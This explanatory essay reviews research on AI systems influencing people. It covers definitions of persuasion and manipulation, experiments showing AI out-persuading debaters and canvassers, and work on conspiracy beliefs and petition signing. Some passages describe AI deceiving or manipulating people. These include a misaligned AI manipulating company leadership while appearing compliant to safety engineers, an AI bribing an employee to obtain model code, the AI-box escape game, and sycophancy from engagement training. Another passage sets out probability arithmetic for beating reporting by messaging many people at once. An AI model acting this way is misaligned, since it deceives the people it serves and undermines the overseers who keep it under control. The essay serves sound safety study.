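# How AI systems could cause harm by persuading, deceiving or hiring people

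## What it means for an AI to cause harm through people

An AI system causes harm through people when it does so by influencing them instead of acting on the world itself. It might persuade them with an argument, use a false identity, build a long friendship, pay them, or give bad advice to an institution such as a health authority. For example, a chatbot cannot open a laboratory door or approve a bank transfer itself, but it could email a technician or an accounts clerk and persuade them to do it.

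Advertisers, confidence tricksters and propagandists worked out most of the techniques long before computers. But *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024), a study mainly from Google DeepMind, gives reasons for treating generative AI as a new case. The AI can adjust its approach to each reply, and over a long relationship it can influence someone in steps too small to notice. It also holds far too many conversations for humans to review. Hundreds of millions of people now encounter AI-generated content every day. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which surveys the evidence for governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge that much of this content's influence is benign or even beneficial.

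An ordinary chatbot influences only the people who open it. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser, email or payments, so it can also seek out and influence other people.

### The steps between a message and a harm

For words on a screen to end in, say, a fraudulent bank transfer, five things have to happen:

1. The words reach a person who is able to do the thing.
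2. That person pays attention for long enough.
3. The person agrees.
4. The person carries out the act, and does it properly.
5. Nobody who could stop the act does so.

Different tricks serve different steps. Spear phishing, a fraudulent message written for one recipient using facts about them, helps with the first three. A sockpuppet, a fake account presented as an independent person, makes a claim look as if strangers support it. The fifth step often depends on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. For example, a supervisor who should have caught the transfer sees that the software has approved it and lets it proceed.

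The chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half the messages reach their target, a fifth of those hold the reader's attention, a tenth of those win agreement, a fifth of the people who agree go on to act, and half of the acts get past the checks. Then one message in a thousand succeeds. Making the text twice as persuasive would raise that to two in a thousand, and so would getting twice as many recipients to read it.

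This affects how to read the evidence, because most experiments measure only the third step, persuasion. Researchers pay people to sit down with a chatbot, which guarantees reach and attention. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) calls persuading the "easy" part and says that getting someone's attention is hard and changing a view they already hold is harder. Bengio and colleagues add that putting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, and that people outside a laboratory face more serious consequences for being wrong. Both points apply most to messages from strangers. An assistant that someone consults every morning already has reach and attention.

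People may also agree with something without acting on it. *Artificial Influence* (Burtell and Woodside, 2023) lists factors that make persuasion effective, drawn from the psychologist Carl Hovland's work in the 1950s: who is speaking (including whether they can offer money), what the message contains, what the audience is already inclined to believe or do, and how long the response lasts. It includes the last factor because people can seem persuaded and then behave exactly as before.

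### Persuasion, manipulation and social engineering

Persuasion is changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, whether or not the reasons given are good. Some writers count threats and force as persuasion, while others use the word only for honest argument. El-Sayed and colleagues take a middle position and define persuasion as influence that a person can at least in theory resist. They distinguish it from coercion, which works by "irresistible incentives" such as an imminent threat of injury, and from exploitation, which takes unjust advantage of someone's circumstances.

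Rational persuasion gives a person reasons and evidence that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation bypasses or exploits a person's judgement, for example by deceiving them, pressuring them or using an emotional weakness. Deception, which means planting false beliefs, is one kind of manipulation, but a person can also be manipulated without being told anything false, as when someone plays on their loneliness to get a favour.

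The main sources define manipulation slightly differently. Bengio and colleagues say a manipulated person changes belief or conduct without fully knowing or understanding what is going on. El-Sayed and colleagues count an AI's output as manipulative if it exploits cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. The difference matters when the victim can feel the pressure. A pensioner who knows that a caller is frightening her, and pays anyway, fits the second definition more easily than the first. The more recent *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) allows for such cases by describing manipulation as "often" covert, which seems right.

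Real conversations mix the two kinds. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites sound medical evidence for exercise and also shames the client about his body. They concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and Bengio and colleagues report that researchers still disagree about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. Anyone who wants to train a model not to manipulate people, or to monitor it for manipulation, therefore has to do so without an agreed way to tell the two apart.

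Social engineering is a narrower term from computer security. It means deceiving or pressuring people into giving access, money, information or approval that they should have withheld. The older official definitions mostly concern secrets. The entry on *social engineering* in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, includes tricking someone into revealing a password. SNIA's dictionary entry on *social engineering* quotes an international standard that also covers manipulating people into performing actions. We need that wider sense to discuss an AI that relies on people to act for it.

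Payment doesn't fit neatly into any of these categories. A courier who accepts a fair wage to carry a parcel has made a reasonable bargain about the money, even if the employer manipulated them by lying about the parcel.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

Someone deceived into a harmless choice may still have a complaint. Many ethicists hold that manipulation in itself wrongs a person, even when other considerations outweigh that wrong, because it takes away the person's control over the decision. El-Sayed and colleagues call this wrong "process harm". Outcome harm is the damage that follows from the changed belief or act, such as lost savings, an injury or a bad vote.

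Honest argument normally causes no process harm, but it can still lead to plenty of harmful outcomes, which a rule against manipulation would not cover. For example, an AI may trigger an eating disorder by giving someone excellent reasons to eat more healthily. Or it may persuade a parent to serve a nutritious meal when neither the AI nor the parent knows that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

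Lawmakers have tended to focus on outcomes. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids manipulative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. El-Sayed and colleagues argue for also considering how the AI persuades people, partly because outcomes depend heavily on the person. For example, advice to count calories helps one user but endangers another who is already underweight. El-Sayed and colleagues also expect manipulation to produce bad outcomes more often, since it leaves people less able to choose well.

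Each kind of harm has a matching measurement. Propensity is how often an AI uses manipulative tactics in a given setting, whether or not they work. Efficacy is how much an AI's influence changes beliefs or behavior, compared with a control group. Researchers often state efficacy in percentage points. If 21% of the control group sign a petition and 40% of people exposed to the AI's influence do, the effect is 19 percentage points.

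*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a study of 10,101 participants in the United States, Britain and India, found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much it influenced people. Developers can count these tactics before releasing a model, but they cannot ethically test its effects by seriously harming volunteers. A model with a low count may still be very effective at manipulation, and one that manipulates clumsily may have no effect.

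### Where the intention comes from

In the most familiar case, a malicious user chooses the goal and uses an AI to pursue it. Criminals use AI-generated text to trick people into handing over money or passwords, and political actors use it to spread extremist views.

The aim may instead belong to the AI system. A misaligned AI pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend. An obvious way to achieve such aims is through people, especially those who decide how much freedom the system gets. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026), a catalogue of behaviours for testers to look for, includes "leadership manipulation". For example, a model might disparage safety objections when advising executives while appearing fully compliant to safety engineers. One warning sign is that the model gives different people different information. The catalogue describes a possible behaviour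 and is not evidence that any deployed system does this.

AI systems can also influence people in harmful ways that nobody intended. Developers tune many products for engagement or user approval, and training strengthens whatever behaviour earned that approval. Flattery earns approval, and so does agreeing with a user who is wrong, which researchers call sycophancy. Burtell and Woodside leave intent out of their definition of AI persuasion because persuasion can be unintended. Their example is Blake Lemoine, the Google engineer who became convinced in 2022 that the company's language model LaMDA was sentient, which Google had never meant it to suggest. Bengio and colleagues cite multiple studies in which products optimised for engagement fostered psychological dependence, reinforced harmful beliefs or encouraged dangerous acts.

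Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, finds this last possibility "much scarier and more interesting" than the other two. In an October 2025 interview, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler), he imagined the whole world talking to one model that learns from everyone and, without intending to, subtly convinces them of something. The interviewer, the economist Tyler Cowen, replied that in a professor's experience people are pretty hard to persuade. That is a good answer to the fear of one overwhelming conversation, but a weaker answer to Altman's worry, which requires only that everyone get a small push in the same direction.

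The boundaries between these kinds of harm are not sharp. A chatbot that flatters its users is doing something its developers did not want, which makes it misaligned on a broad definition. It is more useful to ask whether the system influences the person to achieve a further goal or only as a by-product of pleasing them. Safeguards depend on the answer. Closing a fraudster's account, for example, stops the fraudster but does not correct a model that has learned to flatter.

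### Helpers who know and helpers who do not

An AI may harm the person it influences, as when it gets a pensioner to send away her savings. Often, though, that person helps cause harm to somebody else. An unwitting helper carries out part of a harmful plan without knowing its purpose, while a knowing helper understands the purpose, at least roughly, and goes along out of greed, fear or conviction.

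*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) includes both kinds of helper in one fictional scenario. Advanced AI systems are allowed to affect the public only through consenting humans, so companies employ staff to carry out the machines' instructions, and the staff gradually stop examining them. Elsewhere in the story, a social media AI tries to get a copy of a more powerful system by sending a robot with a bag of cash to an impressionable employee of the company that owns one. The employee, who is also rather afraid of the robot, takes the money and hands over the code. The story is not evidence of how likely such events are, but it shows that relying on each kind of helper has a different weakness. The staff need no bribe because each task looks ordinary, but someone has to divide the plan into such tasks. The bribed employee can do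 the whole job alone, but might have called the police instead.

Whether a person knows the purpose of the work is also separate from whether they know who hired them. They may commit a crime for pay believing that the client is human, or run seemingly harmless errands for a client they know is an AI.

### Where the idea comes from

Some people had proposed keeping a powerful AI in sealed hardware, able to communicate with its programmers only by text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, thought that an AI much cleverer than humans would talk its way out. In 2002 he offered to play the part of the AI in a game against anyone who could not imagine being persuaded. The other player, the gatekeeper, had to keep talking for at least two hours and would win money by refusing to let the AI out. Nathan Russell played for $10 in March and David McFadzean for $20 in July, and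 both let Yudkowsky out.

Only the players know how, because the rules keep everything but the result secret. Yudkowsky's reason for the secrecy was that a sceptic who read the transcript would only say that the argument would never have worked on *him*. Critics answer that keeping laboratory notes secret is contrary to scientific method. The encyclopedia article *AI-box experiment* quotes Yudkowsky on three further games, played after people offered thousands of dollars in stakes. Yudkowsky won the first, lost the next two and then stopped. Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes another game in which the Gatekeeper let the AI out. The results are, as Yudkowsky said, "strictly anecdotal evidence".

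We can learn more from the game's rules than from its score. The gatekeeper is already at the keyboard, may not walk away, can free the AI by typing a phrase, and has sole power over the decision. The rules therefore guarantee four of the five steps, and the game tests only whether the gatekeeper agrees. In other ways the game is harder than real life, because the person playing the AI may not offer real money or win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the phrase, and a real AI would not face these restrictions.

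The philosopher Nick Bostrom widened the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). It lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers" that an AI might use to take control of the world, alongside hacking, strategy, technology research, economic productivity and the ability to improve its own intelligence. According to the reading guide *Superintelligence 8*, which summarises the chapter, an AI could use social manipulation to escape human control, and also to win support and encourage people to act as it prefers. Bostrom also thought an AI could use one skill to gain another, so an AI that was good at AI research but bad with people might build itself the social skills it lacked.

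Yudkowsky was describing a mind superior to ours in general. Altman dropped that condition in a one-sentence post on 25 October 2023, predicting that AI would achieve superhuman persuasion "well before" superhuman general intelligence and that this would bring "some very strange outcomes". He did not say when this would happen or how to test for it. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post, and the press covered it within days, including Lee (2023) in *ChatGPT chief warns of some 'superhuman' skills AI could develop*.

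### Two sums

How persuasive an AI has to be depends on how many people it can try and how many of them it needs to convince. Yudkowsky wrote that where security is lax, a real AI could escape by persuading a night janitor who has a cellphone. He also suggested a harder version of the game, in which a committee of gatekeepers must all agree.

The janitor's case is the one in which any single person will do. Let p be the chance that one person complies, and N the number of people approached. Each refuses with probability 1 − p, all of them refuse with probability (1 − p)^N, and so the chance of at least one success is

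1 − (1 − p)^N.

If p = 0.1%, as with the invented messages above, and N = 5,000, the chance of at least one success is about 99%. With N = 700, it is already about 50%. An AI can therefore fail to persuade almost everyone it contacts and still succeed, if it can make enough attempts and nobody raises the alarm.

Reports from recipients can greatly reduce the chance that anyone complies. Suppose messages go out one at a time, one recipient in a hundred reports the approach, and the first report ends the campaign. The chance that someone complies before anyone reports is then 0.1 / (0.1 + 1), or about 9%, no matter how many people are on the list. Sending all 5,000 messages at once restores most of the 99% chance, if the people who comply act before the warning reaches them.

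For the committee, let k be the number of people who must all agree, each independently of the others. The chance is

p^k.

Even if p were 40%, which would be a very high rate of persuasion, the chance of persuading all five members of a committee would be only about 1%. This assumes that the members decide independently. If four of them always vote with the chair, the AI only has to persuade the chair, and the chance is 40%. The same happens if all five rely on one AI-written briefing and none of them checks it.

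## Changing people's opinions in conversation

Researchers can measure how much an AI's arguments sway people, at least on matters of opinion and when those people have agreed to listen. They have done this with tens of thousands of volunteers, mostly in short typed conversations about politics.

### How a persuasion experiment works

A participant rates a statement, such as a proposed government policy, from 0 (complete disagreement) to 100 (complete agreement). A computer then randomly assigns the participant to a conversation with a persuader or to a control group that nobody tries to persuade. Afterwards the participant rates the statement again.

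The control group is needed because ratings also change for other reasons. People think again about a question they have just answered, or click carelessly. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the conversations begin, so the gap between them afterwards measures what the persuasion did:

effect = average final rating after persuasion − average final rating in the control group.

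If the averages are 62 and 50, the effect is 12 percentage points, because researchers count one point on the scale as one percentage point. Everyone could have moved 12 points, or one person in five could have moved 60 points while the rest didn't move, so the figure does not mean that 12% of people changed their minds.

### AI against debate champions and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the most demanding comparison with human persuaders. The team, mainly from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. They preregistered all four, filing their plans publicly before collecting data. In the first three, an AI or a human argued for one of ten positions on British policy, typically for 14 minutes, and participants did not know which they were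 talking to. The control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, so a pleasant conversation with an AI does not by itself explain the measured effect.

To give the humans a fair chance, the researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 online workers to find the most persuasive ones. They also hired professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues everyone argued about. The last two columns of the table below are in percentage points.

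| Human persuaders | Preparation and pay | Effect on opinion | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None; £12 an hour | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 3 hours of practice; £24 an hour and prizes up to £1,000 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues; £140 an hour and the same prizes | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research; £30 an hour and the same prizes | 8.3 | 4.6 |
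| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | Another 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI systems moved opinion by about 13 points. The most persuasive of the 275 people in the first two experiments, a coached debater, moved it by an estimated 9.9 points. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human.

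The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. Afterwards, they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims. Their effect on people's opinions rose by only one point, which could be due to chance.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. Without these limits, it answered in under a second with 294 words on average, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to roughly the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points.

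That tie is still a cause for concern. An AI posing as a human on a messaging app would have to write at a human pace, since much faster replies would give it away. By this measure, it would still argue as well as a coached debating champion, and its operator could run thousands of copies.

The comparison may have put the humans at somewhat of a disadvantage, because they could not paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply, as a real campaigner could. They were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, so the result does not show whether an AI can be more persuasive than someone's sister or doctor.

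In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The AI, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the canvassers.

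So the AI was about three times as effective as professionals at their own job, although it was persuading people in writing and for very small sums. Giving away 21 pence of a windfall is a real act, but such a small one that it is weak evidence about whether the same AI could get someone to part with their savings.

### Why earlier comparisons found a tie

A year earlier, the published evidence suggested that AI and human persuaders were about equally effective. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants. It used Hedges' g to measure the difference between AI and human persuaders in standard deviations, with positive values meaning that the AI did better. The pooled value was 0.02, which is practically zero.

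The average of zero hid large differences between the results. About three quarters of the variation was beyond what chance would produce. Seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message rather than a conversation, and several used GPT-3, a model from 2020. Hölbling and colleagues found that model, format and topic together explained 82% of the differences between studies. Single messages did worse than conversations by about half a standard deviation, and political topics did worse than health topics.

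The details are less reliable than the general point. The analysis fitted five factors to twelve results, so it may be overfitted, meaning that its formula matches accidents of a small dataset. It also implies that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that format matters. The researchers randomly assigned people to read a 200-word message or have a conversation. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than the message with OpenAI's GPT-4o and 52% more persuasive with its GPT-4.5.

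The tie therefore describes older models that mostly wrote a single message each. It is a reasonable guide to the effect of a leaflet or a mass email, but weak evidence about a recent model that can answer objections.

### What makes an AI persuasive

The 2025 experiments tested which features of an AI affect how persuasive it is. They covered 19 models, 707 political issues and 76,977 people in Britain.

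**Model size** had a modest effect on persuasion. Each tenfold increase in the computation used to train a model moved people's opinions by about 1.6 more points. Among the finished models that companies had released, size had no reliable relationship with persuasion. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, which were probably much larger.

The extra training that companies give a model after it has learned from its huge collection of text mattered more than the amount of computation. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in this extra training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that training a model with a hundred times as much computation would add only 3.2 points.

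The researchers also tried training for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change a person's mind. At every turn, the first model drafted at least twelve replies, and the system sent the one the second model scored highest. This made the open models, whose code anyone can download and modify, 2.3 points more persuasive. A small one, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Training models to imitate successful conversations did not help, and choosing among replies added only 0.6 points to companies' finished models.

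The small model's improvement matters most for misuse because models of that size can run on a laptop, where no company can refuse a request or close an account.

The researchers compared eight **prompting** strategies (ways of instructing the model), including storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values. Simply telling the model to be as persuasive as possible produced an effect of 8.3 points. Telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence produced the largest effect, 10.6 points, an increase of 27%. Moral appeals and deep canvassing, in which the persuader gets people to talk about their own experiences, both did worse than the plain instruction.

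**Personalisation** added only 0.4 points on average and never more than one point. The researchers gave models the participant's starting opinion and reasons, and in some versions also trained them on facts such as age, gender and party. This is evidence against the popular fear that an AI will use someone's profile to find the one argument that works on them. But even the models without a profile could respond to what the person wrote, so the result does not show that tailoring is useless.

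### The number of claims

The number of factual claims the AI made connects most of these results. Models made more claims when they were told to use facts, and also after the extra training that made them more persuasive. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all conditions, and 75% among the companies' own models.

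The 2026 contest fits this account. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no detectable difference between human and AI persuaders.

Still, nobody has shown that the number of claims alone explains how persuasive the AI is. Slowing the AI down also shortened its messages and made people wait, so the experiment can't separate the effects of these changes. Even if the number of claims does matter, it is unclear why. Each claim may persuade a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one point that a person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case, which would be a poor reason to change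 their minds.

The slowed AI's conversations lasted just as long as the fast version's, but it was much less persuasive. This rules out keeping people talking as an explanation for AI's advantage.

### More persuasive, less accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI fact-checker to check 466,769 claims that models made to people in 2025, and it rated 81% of the claims as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually also made them less accurate.

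Telling the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. For GPT-4.5, the share fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The newer GPT-4o, which extra training had made 3.5 points more persuasive, was also 12.5 points less accurate. With every setting chosen for persuasion, the researchers estimated that opinions would shift by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who disagreed at the start. About 30% of the claims in those conditions were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

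The AI does not seem to persuade by lying. When researchers told a large Llama model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The falsehoods seem to come from having to say so much, presumably because a model that has to keep making factual claims runs short of true ones.

Participants in the 2026 experiments did not notice when they were given false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no relationship to whether participants felt that their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match). Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. An operator who does not care about accuracy therefore loses nothing by allowing false claims, at least until somebody else checks them.

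### Voters in three countries

A 2025 study in the journal *Nature* by Hause Lin, Gabriela Czarnek and colleagues tested whether chatbots could sway people's choice between presidential candidates. This is a harder test than housing or transport policy, where opinions may be loosely held, because people usually hold their choice of candidate more firmly. According to the publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the team recruited 2,306 Americans before the 2024 election and assigned each to a chatbot that argued for Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. The bots had instructions to be respectful and rely on facts, and participants knew that the bot would try to persuade them.

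After about six minutes, the pro-Harris bot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. The pro-Trump bot moved likely Harris voters less, by 2.3 points according to Polskie Radio. It also reports that the effects were roughly four times those of video advertisements tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections. People who already agreed with the bot moved only slightly.

The effects were larger than in the United States before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where bots moved opposition supporters by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior member of the team, said in The Star's *Studies* (2025) that about one in ten respondents in those two countries switched when asked how they would vote that day. Americans might have moved less because they had presumably already heard most of the arguments about Trump.

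As in the British experiments, the bots persuaded voters more with policy and evidence than with talk about the candidates' personalities. Some of the evidence was false, and in all three countries the bots arguing for right-wing candidates made more false claims, despite their instructions. An AI may therefore mislead one side's audience more than the other's without anyone asking it to.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

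Psychologists have long treated conspiracy theories as beliefs that resist evidence. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) describes the best-known experiments on AI persuasion. Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against that evidence for three rounds over about eight minutes. The control group talked to the AI about something else.

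Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second, or about a fifth of its starting level. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was only about 6 points for people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world. The researchers found no significant fading when they contacted participants again after ten days and after two months.

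In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which describes inconsistent rules for screening participants in the experiments and stray rows that a coding error had added to the public data. Costello and colleagues released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and still report a reduction of about 20% that lasted two months. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan said in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* that he and his students had reproduced the result in two independent experiments. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 come from the original analysis, but the main finding looks sound.

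Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that conversations with an AI reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories even when they think the AI is a human. People therefore do not seem to be changing their minds out of deference to a machine.

AI can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and had an AI argue for or against it. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against it, a difference small enough to be chance. OpenAI's released version had similar effects in both directions. One participant began 49% confident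 that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour, and finished 99% confident after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

Participants also rated the AI that promoted the theories as more collaborative and its arguments as stronger, perhaps because it was agreeing with something they already half believed.

### What a shift on the scale shows

A person whose rating moves from 40 to 53 has gone from mild opposition to mild support. In some cases the AI did change the person's mind, but a rating given a minute after a one-sided conversation may only reflect the arguments freshest in their memory.

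Follow-up surveys found that these effects shrank over time. One month after the 2025 experiments in Britain, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. The American voters had also partly returned to their earlier views after a month, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. In the longest follow-up, in September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI about Save the Children were no longer detectably more generous than those who had talked to a canvasser.

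So most of the shift on policy questions was temporary. The part that lasted suggests that some people did change their minds, because those who had only told the researchers what they wanted to hear would have had little reason to keep doing so months later.

The reason the conspiracy results lasted better is unknown. One possibility is that the main evidence for a theory about a past event can be permanently discredited, while people hear new arguments about tax or immigration every week. Some of the difference may also be because the conspiracy results were followed up much sooner, after two months.

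Counterarguments are another check on persuasion. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, a second conversation corrected the false claims immediately after the first. Belief in the theory dropped by 19 points, ending about 6 points lower than before the first conversation. The participant whose belief in the aircraft theory had reached 99% finished at 10%. Views that changed this much in both directions within an hour were not settled after the first conversation, though the researchers had deliberately chosen theories that people were unsure about.

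People may also hold a new belief without wanting to express it publicly. In a later experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in the chosen theory by 23 points, but the share of people willing to post in its favour on social media rose by only about 9 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Arguing against the theories had a much larger effect on what people would post. Private agreement is therefore a poor guide to what someone will do in public, and petition signing and other acts need to be measured separately.

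Short-lived persuasion can still be harmful, because many harmful acts take only a moment. An accounts clerk who believes a false story for ten minutes can transfer money, and doubting the story later won't bring the money back. A voter only has to be persuaded on election day. Fading matters most for slow aims, such as changing what a whole country thinks, where a change that fades within a year may do little damage. An operator with such an aim could try repeating the conversation, but Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repetition sustains the effect.

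### When the information is true

If AI persuades mainly by giving people facts, it may simply be informing them. In the 2024 conspiracy experiments, a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. People who gave up a false belief because of these claims were better off, and they seem to have been persuaded rationally.

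Arguing for the truth also gives a persuader some advantage. Costello and colleagues repeated their 2026 experiment with one added instruction to GPT-4o, to use only accurate arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell by roughly two thirds, to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them barely changed, at 11.0 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was told to argue for a theory, GPT-4o did not do so, and it often ended up arguing against the theory as it laid out the facts.

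But in the conversations where the model did promote the theory, it kept about 64% of its usual effect while saying mostly true things. It picked suggestive facts, left out context and put true statements side by side to imply a false conclusion, which is usually called paltering. A fact-checker checking such a conversation line by line may find nothing to correct.

The listener may also have little real chance to inspect the reasons. Thirty-seven claims in 14 minutes is one every 23 seconds, including the time the person spends typing. Nobody can check claims that fast, and the participants could not tell the true ones from the false ones. A conversation like this has the form of rational persuasion, but the person has to take most of the claims on trust.

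The remaining danger is that whoever instructs the AI chooses the conclusion before the conversation starts. Suppose an AI is trying to persuade a laboratory technician to skip a safety check. It could accurately explain that the check delays urgent work, that it has found nothing for three years and that other laboratories have dropped it. The technician could understand all of this, but the AI might have left out the one fact that mattered.

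## Getting people to act, in experiments and outside them

A laboratory technician may agree with an AI system that a safety check is pointless and still carry it out. Skipping it could mean leaving a blank on a form that a supervisor reads, and the technician may not think the argument is worth losing a job over. Other acts cost money or take up an afternoon. If the chance to act comes days later, the technician has time to forget, cool off, or mention the idea to a colleague who strongly disagrees. None of these obstacles are present when a researcher asks for an opinion a minute after the conversation.

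Suppose each person has a limit to how much trouble they will go to for a given cause, and a conversation raises everyone's limit by 10 units (the numbers here are invented). If an act involves 20 units of trouble, the conversation persuades the people whose limit was between 10 and 20, and there may be many of them. If it involves 200 units, the conversation persuades only people whose limit was already at least 190, and there may be none. The same conversation can therefore persuade many people to do something easy but nobody to do something demanding, because it only changes what people do if they were already nearly willing.

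### Signing a real petition

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) studied people's behaviour in two preregistered experiments for the UK AI Security Institute. The experiments took place in September 2025 and March 2026 and involved 14,779 British adults in total.

Each person rated a real petition, on a subject like nuclear weapons, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs, and then chatted with an AI for about seven minutes. The AI had instructions to get the person to sign without revealing this aim. The control group chatted with an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. Everyone could then sign by entering their full name and email address and agreeing to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The researchers counted a signature only if the person completed every step.

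The conversation raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second. Citing the Institute's review of its research, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers* that the underlying signing rates were about 21% without the persuasion and about 40% with it. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed other randomised experiments on petitions and found that the conversation's effects matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages.

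The AI was less successful at getting people to put in effort. In the first experiment, people could raise 3 pence for the organisation with each click of a button, up to 100 clicks. The conversation added only 2.3 clicks on average, and even that effect depended on a single petition about child poverty. People could also donate from their bonuses, which ranged from 50 pence to £4, and the conversation raised the average donation by 8 pence. The measures are too different for an exact comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect if persuasion works best on acts that require little effort or money.

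### People who already agree

In the earlier British experiments, facts and evidence were the best way to change opinions. They worked well on opinions here too, but of the eight strategies in the second experiment, they produced the fewest signatures.

| What the AI had instructions to do | Effect on signing, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Choose freely among all the strategies | 23.7 |
| Get the person to plan when and how to act | 21.2 |
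| Lead the person from small commitments to larger ones | 20.6 |
| Give facts and evidence about the issue | 16.2 |

The other four strategies, which included stirring up moral outrage and asking people to imagine regretting inaction, had results between those in the last two rows. So every strategy worked, and the best beat the worst by only 7.5 points. An operator who wants signatures has much more to gain from talking to more people than from finding the right technique.

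Hackenburg and colleagues also looked at whether the versions of the AI that changed opinions most also won the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and instructions, the correlation was 0.05, which is close to zero. But with only 15 combinations, the standard formula shows that the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, so the result does not prove that changing people's opinions is unrelated to getting them to act.

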